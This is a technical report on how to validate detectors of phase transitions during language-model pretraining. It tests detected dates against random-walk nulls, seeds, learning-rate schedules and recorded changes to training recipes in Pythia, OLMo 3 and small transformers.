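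| 40,000 | Layer 3 | No matching peak | Odd checkpoint |
| 50,000 | Layer 4 | No matching peak | No matching peak |
| 80,000 | Layer 4 | Peak | Odd checkpoint |

At *L* = 6, the output curves for the short prompts and for 20 longer passages of web text also peaked at the start of training, when the model learns fastest. The only later peak they shared with the weights was the one near step 80,000. Arnold and colleagues say this peak may be related to the change in layer 4.

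That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The score averages six checkpoints on each side, so a tolerance of 6,000 steps is reasonable. About 46,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps fall within 6,000 steps of one of the four weight peaks, so a randomly chosen step would match a peak 32% of the time. The odd checkpoint near step 80,000 may also have affected the *L* = 6 curve, because averaging shrinks an outlier without removing it. Recomputing the curve without that checkpoint would show whether a lasting change remains.

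The three odd checkpoints also fall near weight peaks, and Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the two are linked. If the timings were random and independent, all three checkpoints would fall near peaks about 3% of the time, which hints at a link. But the link could come from damaged checkpoint files rather than from learning, because a damaged file would disturb both the weights and the outputs computed from them.

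Some peaks also moved when the prompt changed. Arnold and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns different kinds of behaviour at different times. A validator can test this explanation by using several prompts for each kind of behaviour. If it is right, prompts for the same kind should give similar dates, even if the dates differ between kinds.

### Scores that collapse and recover in OLMo 3 and Apertus

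A checkpoint that behaves oddly is not necessarily damaged. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) on tasks with a misleading superficial pattern. In one task, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer to the next sum breaks the sequence, so a model that continues the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic gets it wrong.

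The larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this task after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings, which Wen and colleagues call "mode-hopping", occurred on other tasks and in Apertus. A detector with a window of one checkpoint would report two transitions here, although neither change lasted.

The test has 494 questions, so the random choice of questions would move a score of 81% by only about two points. Wen and colleagues also averaged scores over four random selections of the solved examples, then tested several other explanations.

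The first possible explanation was that the evaluation is unstable in general. The same checkpoints were also tested on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge, and their scores stayed stable throughout pretraining. This rules out a badly damaged checkpoint, which would have done worse on everything. But the ordinary datasets don't fully match the difficult tasks, because their questions offer no tempting wrong answer. A small shift in the model's preferences could reverse its answers on the pattern task and leave the ordinary scores unchanged.

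Another possibility was that accuracy exaggerates a small change. But the swings remained when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the wrong one, and when they plotted the results against computation instead of tokens. This is good evidence against a pure threshold effect.

The replacement score is still most sensitive when the two answers are about equally likely. If only two answers are possible and *d* is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct one, the score is

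$$P(\text{correct})-P(\text{wrong})=\tanh(d/2)$$

A fall in *d* from 1 to −1 moves the score from 0.46 to −0.46, but an equal fall from 4 to 2 moves it only from 0.96 to 0.76. A validator who wants to know how much the model's preference changed should therefore also plot *d*.

Wen and colleagues next asked whether a single training step could flip the behaviour, as might happen if training bounced between the walls of a steep valley in the loss surface. They loaded a checkpoint and its saved optimiser state (the optimiser is the program that updates the weights), trained for one more step on randomly chosen pretraining documents, and measured the answers again. The change was negligible, even with small batches and a learning rate of 0.01. The collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens therefore did not come from saving the model at one unlucky step. The test is weaker evidence about how long the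 collapse lasted, because changes too small to see in one step can add up over the roughly 20 billion tokens between checkpoints.

Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them, so the instability is not just jitter around a stable average.

These tests make it hard to dismiss the swings as measurement error. They also raise a problem with treating brief changes as outliers to be averaged away, as Arnold and colleagues do. A long window suits a detector of lasting transitions, but it would hide repeated losses and recoveries of an ability, which a safety team might want to know about. The validator should state which kind of change the detector is meant to find.

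### Agreement across datasets and paraphrases

Wen and colleagues then tested whether a checkpoint that does badly on one dataset does badly on others. In another of their tasks, the examples in the prompt have reversed labels, so that positive film reviews are marked negative, and the model has to follow the examples instead of its usual understanding of the words.

Researchers used a language model to write two paraphrased versions each of SST-2 and IMDB, which are sets of film reviews. Scores on the paraphrases rose and fell closely together across checkpoints. The swings therefore did not depend on the exact wording of the reviews, which is what a resampling check should establish.

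Scores on SST-2 and IMDB had a correlation of only 0.43, although both datasets test the same concept. A straight-line fit to one score therefore explains about 18% of the variation in the other. In an earlier blog version of the study, Wen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between sentiment datasets and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. Larger models had higher correlations on average.

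They say the figure is low because IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words such as "happy" or "sad", which pull the model back to its usual answer. The close agreement between paraphrases fits this explanation, since a paraphrase keeps the same cues.

Agreement between paraphrases shows that the change is real, but the weak agreement between datasets shows that it is narrow. An event defined as "the model learns to follow reversed labels" would have different dates on SST-2 and IMDB, so a detector that reported a single date could not be right about both.

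The choice of questions can also limit what resampling shows. In another task, the model reads biographical facts about a historical figure and answers questions that require working out who the person is. For one figure, the larger OLMo 3 model's accuracy on indirect questions, such as the name of the person's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Wen and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question but asked only five questions per figure. More samples make each question's score more precise, but a change in the model's answer to one question can still move the average by 20 points.

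### LLC stages and structures inside the model

A stronger check compares the detector with something measured in a different way. Hoogland and colleagues did this for the five stages that they found from flat points in the LLC curve of a small language model. They computed a range of separate measurements at each checkpoint and looked for changes that coincided with the stages:

| Stage (steps) | Change in LLC | Change found with other measurements |
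|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | It starts to use word position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | Induction heads form, and the model gains more from a longer context |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | None found |

These measurements do not use the loss surface, so errors in the LLC estimate would not affect them. To measure a previous-token head, for example, Hoogland and colleagues fed the model random token sequences and recorded how much attention the head gave to the token before the current one. To test whether position mattered, they set the model's position information to zero and measured how much the loss rose.

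The first boundary has the best support. The distance between the model's predictions and simple token-pair statistics was smallest around step 900, and removing position information began to hurt performance at the same time. A validator can compare when both changes happened with the boundary.

The evidence for the later boundaries is weaker, because the stages cover the whole run and any change must fall inside one of them. The previous-token heads strengthened through both the third and fourth stages, and some first-layer heads had begun to attend more to the previous token in the second. The parts of the induction circuit also began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs. The ordering is plausible, but the boundaries do not clearly mark when each structure forms.

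Hoogland and colleagues also searched for matching changes after they had found the stages. With enough measurements, such a search is likely to find a matching change in most stages. They describe their evidence as suggestive and report that they found nothing in the last stage. In a stricter test, researchers would list the structures and a rule for dating each one before computing the LLC curve.

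The LLC estimate relies on random noise. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed so that every checkpoint received the same noise and the same batches of data, which smooths the LLC curve. When they used different noise at each checkpoint, the curve had the same overall shape but more scatter, especially late in training. Sharing noise is a sensible way to compare neighbouring checkpoints, but the smooth curve understates the error in each estimate. A consistency check should therefore repeat the whole calculation with new noise and test whether the boundaries move.

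Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates for their second model, a small transformer trained to solve regression problems, with different seeds. The standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training. The LLC changed by +21.4, +149, −12.3, −44.1 and +3.6 over the model's five stages. The last change is smaller than the standard deviation, and they found no structural change in that stage either.

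On the same regression model, they compared the LLC with two measures of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of all its eigenvalues. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising.

This disagreement does not show which signal is wrong. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the steepest directions dominate the curvature measures, while the LLC also responds to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. If so, the LLC and the curvature measures should disagree. A validator should therefore decide in advance which signals ought to change together. Otherwise, they could count every agreement as support and explain away every disagreement.

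### What a random walk would show

A change-point algorithm can find boundaries in a series that only drifts. A random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, contains no transition. Yet splitting one at its midpoint removes, on average, half of the squared deviation from the mean. The same split removes only about 2% in a series of 50 independent readings around a fixed level. An algorithm whose penalty suits independent noise will therefore find boundaries in almost any long random walk, and model weights drift more like a random walk than like independent readings.

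For a single number followed over training, the validator can make a null series by taking the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, giving each a random sign, and adding them up again. Running the unchanged detector on 1,000 such series shows how many dates it reports, and how high its score gets, when the direction of movement is random. If its results on the real run are not unusual by comparison, the dates it reports there are not evidence of a transition.

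Xu applied a version of this test to the share of weight movement along a single main direction in the grokking runs on SCAN and nested brackets. The artificial paths had steps of the same length as the real ones but in random directions. In runs that grokked, the main direction captured 70–90% of the movement, more than three standard deviations above the share for the random paths. In runs without weight decay, it captured only 15–30%.

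The random paths are a much harder comparison than the runs without weight decay. For a long random walk with equal steps in many dimensions, the *k*th main direction captures a share of about

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variation, which is 61% for the first. A figure of 80% therefore looks dramatic beside 15–30% but only moderately high beside 61%. Xu also reports 40–60% for the weights in the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), which is no more than an equal-step walk would give. For those weights, the result depends on the details of the artificial paths.

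Hoogland and colleagues also had to rule out a random walk as the explanation. When they plotted their model's position information along its main directions, it formed smooth looping curves, which random walks also produce. But the first direction captured 94.2% of the variation at step 6,400, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They infer that the model had arranged positions roughly along a line, which would help an attention head find recent tokens.

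A matched random walk is good at showing that movement has a consistent direction, but it is a weak test of isolated jumps. It keeps the size and timing of every step, so if the real series has one huge jump, every artificial series has a jump of the same size at the same time. To test isolated jumps, the validator needs an artificial series built from stretches of training that are known to be quiet.

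A validator who chooses among many versions of a signal also needs a null comparison. Wen and colleagues tested whether several measures of model complexity, including RankMe, tracked the swings in their tasks. They computed each measure at every layer and kept the layer with the highest correlation. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers put through the same selection reached 0.4. On one dataset, RankMe had a correlation of +0.65 at one layer and −0.67 at another, so someone who looked at only one layer could have reached either conclusion.

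### When two signals are really one

Agreement between signals is persuasive only if no single accident could have moved them all. Suppose each of two signals has a 10% chance of a false alarm near a given date. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the signals always err together, which is the same as for one signal alone.

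*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* relies heavily on such agreement. The paper reports a transition at epochs 230–250 in a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The model generated 30,000 characters of text at each checkpoint. The paper divides this text into windows of 21 words, labels each word correct if it appears in the training text and incorrect otherwise, and calculates several statistics. These include average word length, the number of different words, the dispersion and the KL divergence. The dispersion is the variance of a count divided by its mean, and it equals 1 for randomly scattered events, which follow a Poisson distribution. The KL divergence measures how far the counts are from that distribution. The paper describes these as multiple independent measures whose agreement rules out an artefact.

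All of them come from the same generated text, so an odd sample would affect every one. Some are also tied together by arithmetic. Each window contains 21 words, so the counts of correct and incorrect words always add up to 21 and have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability *q*, independently, the dispersion is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for incorrect ones:

| Share of correct words *q* | Dispersion, correct words | Dispersion, incorrect words | KL divergence, correct words |
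|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

As the model learns to spell, correct words move from random scatter to regular spacing and their KL divergence rises, while the reverse happens for incorrect words. The paper presents this exchange as the signature of the transition, but a slow, steady rise in the share of correct words would also produce it. Around the transition, however, the dispersion of correct words returned towards 1 while their KL divergence rose, whereas under independence the KL divergence would fall. This discrepancy is the part worth testing on fresh text.

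With little extra compute, the validator could generate two separate samples at each checkpoint and compute one statistic from each, so that chance variation in a shared sample could not make the statistics agree. Both statistics would still depend on the fraction of correct words, so the validator should also plot that fraction and check whether the other measures add information beyond it.

*Crosscoding Through Time*, which studies how a model's internal features change during pretraining, has a similar problem with shared inputs. To decide which checkpoints to compare, the researchers plotted accuracy on grammar tests against training time, together with a map of how similar the middle layer's activity was at each pair of checkpoints. They picked the checkpoints that looked critical, which for Pythia-1B were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Both signals come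 from the same test sentences, so they are not fully independent.

Dates chosen by eye also cannot be tested for consistency, because there is no window or threshold to vary and nobody can apply the same judgement to 1,000 artificial series. The researchers treated changes in internal activity as informative even after accuracy had levelled off, so neither agreement nor disagreement between the plots could count against a choice. This matters little for their main purpose of finding checkpoints that differ enough to be worth comparing. But it would be a mistake to cite the checkpoints as dated transitions, or to treat the different features found at them as confirmation, since any two distant checkpoints are likely to have different features.

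### Consistent dates that mean nothing

A rule that always reports step 20,000 gives the same date for every window, prompt and scoring rule. Only the test on the artificial series reveals the problem, because the rule reports step 20,000 there too. A detector can pass even that test and still give an uninformative date, because it can respond to a real change unrelated to ability, like the tokeniser-related peak between 2020 and 2021.

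Failing a consistency check is much more informative than passing one. The peaks near steps 20,000 and 40,000 disappear at *L* = 6, so they are not lasting transitions in Pythia's outputs, whatever caused them. Even if they had remained, a validator would not know whether the model had gained a skill, changed its style or reacted to a change in the training recipe.

To show that their scores mattered, Wen and colleagues needed results from outside their own tests. They picked two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3 model, one that did well across their tasks (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second 29.8%. After general training, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words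 of a harmful answer, and the second 21%. The first also did better than a few other nearby checkpoints. These results are evidence that the tests measure something useful about a checkpoint, but they come from a handful of checkpoints in one run and do not confirm when any change between them happened.

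## Testing whether the dates recur in other runs

A detector can give consistent dates within one run even when it is responding to something peculiar to that run, such as an unusual batch of text. Comparing its dates across runs can reveal this. Most published comparisons show that a detector's dates are similar across runs. Far fewer show that the alarm comes earlier in runs that change earlier, which matters more to a developer watching a single run.

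### What differs between the runs

| What differs | What recurring dates support | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (initial weights and data order) | The date is not an accident of one run | A shared learning-rate schedule, or the dating rule itself |
| Model size | The date does not depend on the number of weights | The same two causes, plus the text, if all sizes read it in the same order |
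| Recipe, such as batch size or learning rate | The detector follows the model, if event and alarm move together | A signal that responds directly to the recipe |
| Model family | The order of changes is general, as with the order in which different families learned Liu and colleagues' tasks | Little, but dates in steps or tokens are rarely comparable |

All ten sizes of the original Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so a date that recurs across them could be caused by the text used at that step. The extra PolyPythias seeds remove this explanation because each seed shuffles the documents before packing them into training sequences. But each seed also starts from different weights, so when the dates differ between two seeds, it is unclear whether the weights or the data order caused the difference.

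### Ten seeds at five sizes

The largest study of recurring dates in language models comes from van der Wal and colleagues. For each of five Pythia sizes, they fitted a hidden Markov model to ten runs, using 14 summary statistics of the weights at all 154 checkpoints. They gave every model five states, which was close to the best number at each size and made the sizes comparable. A typical run passes through the states in order, which gives four dates. The average dates and their spread across seeds, in thousands of steps, were:

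| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million, without two outlier seeds | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

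In the four smaller sizes, the spread never exceeds 3,500 steps in a run of 143,000. The dates differ more between sizes, with the second change coming at step 18,000 in one and step 42,000 in another. At 410 million parameters, the first three dates vary by more than 20,000 steps even without the outliers, and van der Wal and colleagues do not explain why.

The two outliers are seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Their final accuracy was far from that of the other seeds, and their training loss had sudden spikes. Their training maps also differed. Both runs entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the usual way, and later fell back to an earlier state. The differences in the maps began long before the test scores dropped, which is good evidence that the map responds to large differences between runs.

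Van der Wal and colleagues then counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final accuracy. The regression explained 99% of the variation between seeds at 410 million parameters, and 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% at the smaller sizes. The lower figures are weak evidence that the counts predict accuracy, because the regression has only ten runs and four free predictors (the five counts always add up to 154). With that few runs, it would explain 4/9 of the variation, or 44%, on average even if the counts were unrelated to accuracy.

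The 99% is well above that level, but it comes from very few runs, and seed 4 alone accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the fitted scores. The result shows that a training map can pick out a run that has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the map can rank ordinary runs. Hidden Markov models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter runs did almost as well when applied to the 410-million-parameter runs (96–97%), while the one fitted to the smallest size reached only 18%.

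The prediction also comes late because the regression failed until it had at least 120,000 of the run's 143,000 steps. A developer hoping to stop a bad run early would have used 84% of the compute by then.

### The same time but a different place

A detector that watches particular parts of a network can miss a transition that happens elsewhere in another run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. In all of them, attention to the previous token rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000, and slightly earlier in larger models. The position of the heads varied much more than the timing. In the smallest model, the strongest head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

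*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for heads that attend to a clarifying word, such as "marinated" before "lamb". In nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the biggest changes all came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the key head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A detector that tracks only one layer-3 head would therefore miss the change in about half of the runs. A detector that takes the highest score over all heads avoids this problem.

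Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the attention curves of runs of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem, because any two curves that stay low and then jump between the same two checkpoints correlate almost perfectly, even if one run changed several hundred steps before the other.

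### Dates that the learning-rate schedule could produce

All fifty runs in the PolyPythias study share one learning-rate schedule. The rate climbs during a warm-up that ends around step 2,000, then falls along a cosine curve. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the shift in the models' internal representations of grammar and meaning between checkpoints roughly follows this schedule, peaking near the end of the warm-up and then declining. A detector that responds to the size of the weight updates would therefore find the same dates in every seed, whatever the models were learning.

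The end of the warm-up is also close to the time when induction heads form. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of differently seeded Pythia models diverge, using five seeds at each size. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models guess almost uniformly.
- From step 16 to 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each word is.
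- From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge as they start to use context.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

In-context learning rises at the last turning point, which suggests that induction heads help stabilise training. But Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may have created artefacts in this period. Running more seeds with the same schedule cannot separate the two explanations, but training a few small models with a longer warm-up could, because a turning point set by the schedule should shift when the warm-up changes.

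### Dates that smooth drift could produce

The dating rule can also create identical dates when nothing sudden happens. Suppose a statistic rises in a straight line with slope *a* over *T* steps, and a detector approximates it with five flat pieces of lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ₅. A piece of length ℓ leaves a squared error of *a*²ℓ³/12, so the total is

$$\frac{a^2}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ell_i^3,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5}\ell_i=T$$

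Making two neighboring pieces more equal in length always reduces the sum of cubes, so the best fit cuts the line into equal fifths. The slope only multiplies the total, so it does not affect where the cuts fall. In a run of 143,000 steps, they fall at 28,600, 57,200, 85,800 and 114,400 in every seed and at every model size, although the line contains no transition.

Two features of real runs move these cuts. Pythia's 11 checkpoints before step 1,000 pull the boundaries earlier. Many statistics also change quickly at first and then slow down, which has the same effect. The table compares the best five-piece fits to three smooth curves with the measured dates for two sizes, in thousands of steps:

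| Series | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, evenly spaced checkpoints | 28.6 | 57.2 | 85.8 | 114.4 |
| Straight line, Pythia's 154 checkpoints | 22.7 | 52.8 | 82.9 | 113.0 |
| Square root of the step, Pythia's 154 checkpoints | 4.7 | 27.1 | 59.0 | 98.0 |
| Measured, 70 million parameters | 6 | 28 | 58 | 94 |
| Measured, 14 million parameters | 5 | 38 | 72 | 108 |

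The straight lines do not match the measured dates. The square-root curve comes within 4,000 steps of all four dates at 70 million parameters, but misses three of the four at 14 million by about 10,000 steps or more. This does not show that smooth drift explains the Pythia dates, because the square root is one of many possible curves, and the real model fits 14 statistics at once and allows for their correlations. Van der Wal and colleagues also write that they standardised the statistics across seeds for each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would remove any drift that all the runs share, but also most of what could make ten runs change state together. The comparison does show that stable, well-ordered dates are not by themselves evidence of abrupt change.

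Statisticians have documented the same effect. Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection*, ran a step-fitting method on 1,000 simulated series for each of several curves with linear trends. The method reported almost no boundaries in the flattest trends, but in steeper ones it reported false boundaries, which tended to fall near the middle of the trend or spread out along it. Romano, Rigaill and Fearnhead (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, warn that the default versions of common algorithms can greatly overestimate the number of changes when the average drifts. Their alternative models the drift as a random walk and looks for jumps on top of it.

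A validator can check for this problem with the runs already available by smoothing each run's statistics heavily enough to remove any abrupt change, then refitting the detector. If the dates barely move, they do not depend on abrupt changes. The validator can also check whether the statistics change faster at the boundaries than in the middle of the states.

### From shared dates to individual runs

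A rule that always reports the same step gives perfectly reproducible dates but cannot distinguish a fast run from a slow one. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the early changes of state may be too consistent across seeds to show whether they are related to circuits such as induction heads. If every run changes state at the same step, there is no variation to compare with the time the circuit forms.

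Earlier results from Hu and colleagues fit this. Their training maps predicted when a run would learn, but only where different seeds took different paths through the map. When they removed two stabilising features from an image classifier (batch normalisation and residual connections), the paths differed and the map explained 91% of the variation in learning time. In the standard classifier, all 40 runs took the same path and the map explained 9%, which was not significant. The more alike the runs are, the less useful they are for testing whether a detector tracks them.

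Testing whether the dates recur requires many runs with the same recipe, a separate criterion for the event, and enough checkpoints to detect differences between runs. Howe's experiment in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* meets these conditions. The 30 small transformers that could learn induction differed only in their seeds, and the alarm came from the previous-token rule. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. This small range barely passed the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set in advance.

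Howe compared the order of the alarms with the order of the events, using a rank correlation. For comparison, Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, with the threshold chosen after seeing the results to make it as good as possible:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below its best threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
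| Early, partial gain from copying | −0.03 | none useful |

The loss rule ranks the runs just as well, but it mostly detects the change while it is happening, and in at least one run it fired 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to judge the rules by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake. A validator should report the correlation and the lead time together, because a signal that fires at the moment of the event will rank runs almost perfectly without giving any advance warning.

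The previous-token score raises an alarm about 15% of the training time before the event. Across 30 runs, the 95% interval for the correlation between alarm and event is 0.911 to 0.995, which firmly establishes the link in this set-up.

Howe also used the alarms to forecast the event, predicting that it would occur 975 steps after the alarm. Howe measured the errors of this prediction on half of the seeds and used them to set the width of a window meant to contain 90% of events, a technique called split-conformal prediction. The windows were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. If the events were spread evenly between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a fixed 300-step window would catch about 17% of them, so the forecasts track individual runs.

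The results in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) are harder to interpret. The paper gives a formula that predicts the time left until grokking from how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its directions. When each of ten seeds was left out of the fit in turn, the average error was 3.2%, but that figure applies one step before grokking, when a forecast has no practical value. The paper also reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first moment the error fell below 20%. Nobody can identify that moment until the run has grokked, and the error could rise again afterwards. The most useful figure is the typical error for a single run, which has a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps, or a range of roughly ±6,000. About 45% of the variation comes from differences between seeds that the formula does not capture.

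### A frozen rule on new configurations

Repeating a run with different seeds cannot show whether a rule still works when the training recipe changes. Howe therefore fixed the whole rule, including the alarm threshold and the forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before training new models to test it.

In one test, the model was wider and the text less repetitive. The event fell inside the window in all 10 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.988. In another, Howe used an artificial language with different word-pair statistics. There, 9 of 10 events fell inside the window, the rate it was designed for, and the correlation was 0.952. The median lead stayed close to 1,000 steps in both tests, and the three negative runs in each produced no false alarms. These are good results for a frozen rule, although 10 successes out of 10 are still compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

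Howe then asked why a fixed delay of 975 steps had worked until then. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The event would then come about 2,200 steps after the alarm, far outside the window. The earlier tests had passed because their changes happened to leave the pace of learning roughly the same.

Across 80 runs pooled from all the configurations, Howe found that the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84.3% and a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. The event therefore came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Because this pattern came from old runs, Howe fixed a window of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step before testing it on five runs at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the window, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

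This window is much easier to hit than the original one. For an alarm at step 5,500, the two rules give:

| Rule | Forecast for the event | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | steps 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 steps |
| Proportional | steps 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 steps |

The proportional window is almost as wide as the whole range of events in the original 30 runs. Passing the test is evidence that the rule also works at a different pace of training, but it is little evidence about whether the rule can distinguish one seed from another. The five observed ratios were close together, so a narrower window might also have worked, but checking this would need a new test.

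The proportion may also be specific to this ability. In grokking on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the lead time grows as the grokking time to the power 1.27, across 43 runs and a 300-fold range of learning rates. If grokking takes twice as long, the lead grows 2.4-fold, while under Howe's rule it would only double. Part of the closeness of Xu's fit (R² = 0.97) is built in, because the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the grokking time appears on both sides of the formula. Howe suggests, without testing it, that skills competing for the same weight updates may be responsible for the 84.3%. Until someone explains the proportion, a validator should measure it separately for each ability and architecture.

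### Why the public Pythia suites cannot supply this test

The public checkpoints of the five suites that Howe examined cannot provide the same test on real language models, because they reveal no differences between runs in when induction heads formed. The suites cover three model sizes and two versions of the training data, but all of them had formed induction heads by the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, and none could copy repeated text at the previous checkpoint, at 1.07 billion.

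The recipe is probably the reason, because the five suites share a batch size and a context length. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many combinations of the two and fitted a formula for the number of updates *U* before induction heads start to form:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here *B* is the batch size in sequences and *C* is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed dates, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. At each of six settings, three seeds gave similar dates.

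A formula based on the recipe gives the same date for every seed, so it cannot predict which run will be early. It can also be inaccurate for a single recipe. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts induction at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe still found no induction at 1.07 billion tokens, so it came at least 30% later than predicted. That gap is as large as the difference between the fastest and slowest of Howe's 30 seeds. A formula can correlate highly with the observed dates over a huge range of recipes and still make errors of this size.

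PolyPythias provides ten seeds per recipe, but its checkpoints are too far apart to show small differences in when the seeds change. The checkpoints closest to the change are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If the ten seeds vary as much as Howe's did and the fastest forms induction heads at step 700, the slowest would form them at about step 920, and all ten would be dated to step 1,000. These checkpoints would therefore show the close agreement between seeds that Trott found whether the true dates were identical or 200 steps apart.

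Other public model families can confirm the order of events but not much about their timing. Howe applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo models. In the first, the previous-token head had formed by 8 billion tokens, and the ability to copy first passed its threshold at the 12-billion-token checkpoint. In the second, the corresponding checkpoints were at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens, so the head could have preceded copying by almost nothing or by nearly 20 billion tokens. The head came first in all three families, which supports the mechanism. The token counts at which these events occur differ between families, since the first OLMo model learned to copy after more than 8 billion tokens and Pythia could do so by 2.1 billion.

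The harder test requires doing the training runs and saving frequent checkpoints around the expected event. This is practical for small models, since Howe trained all 118 language models in the project on a single consumer graphics card.

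## Testing alarms against documented changes to training

A developer with one large run cannot train thirty copies of it, but can test a detector against documented changes within that run. Developers usually record when they stop raising the learning rate, switch to new text, lengthen the context or start training on conversations. At these points in an otherwise unlabelled run, a validator knows for certain that something changed. If the detector's alarms fall there more often than chance would produce, it responds to real changes in training. This test does not show whether it responds to changes in the model's abilities, which is harder to establish.

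### The changes that developers record

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gives one of the most detailed public records. For the smaller model, the dates in tokens are:

| Tokens seen | Recorded change |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | The learning rate reaches its peak after a warm-up of 2,000 steps |
| About 2.5 trillion | The learning rate starts to fall more slowly, because the developers stretched the rest of its schedule |
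| 5.93 trillion | Mid-training begins: 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics, question answering and instructions |
| 6.03 trillion | Long-context training begins: 50 billion tokens, with the context limit rising from 8,192 to about 65,000 tokens |
| 6.08 trillion | Fine-tuning begins |

Fine-tuning also has stages, and each one replaces both the data and the training objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. In the reinforcement learning used for OLMo 3, it receives rewards mostly for answers that a program can check.

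These events differ greatly in size. At 2.5 trillion tokens, the developers stretched the remaining half of a 5-trillion-token learning rate schedule from 2.5 trillion tokens to 3.43 trillion. The learning rate fell about 27% more slowly from then on but did not jump, so a validator should not expect an alarm there.

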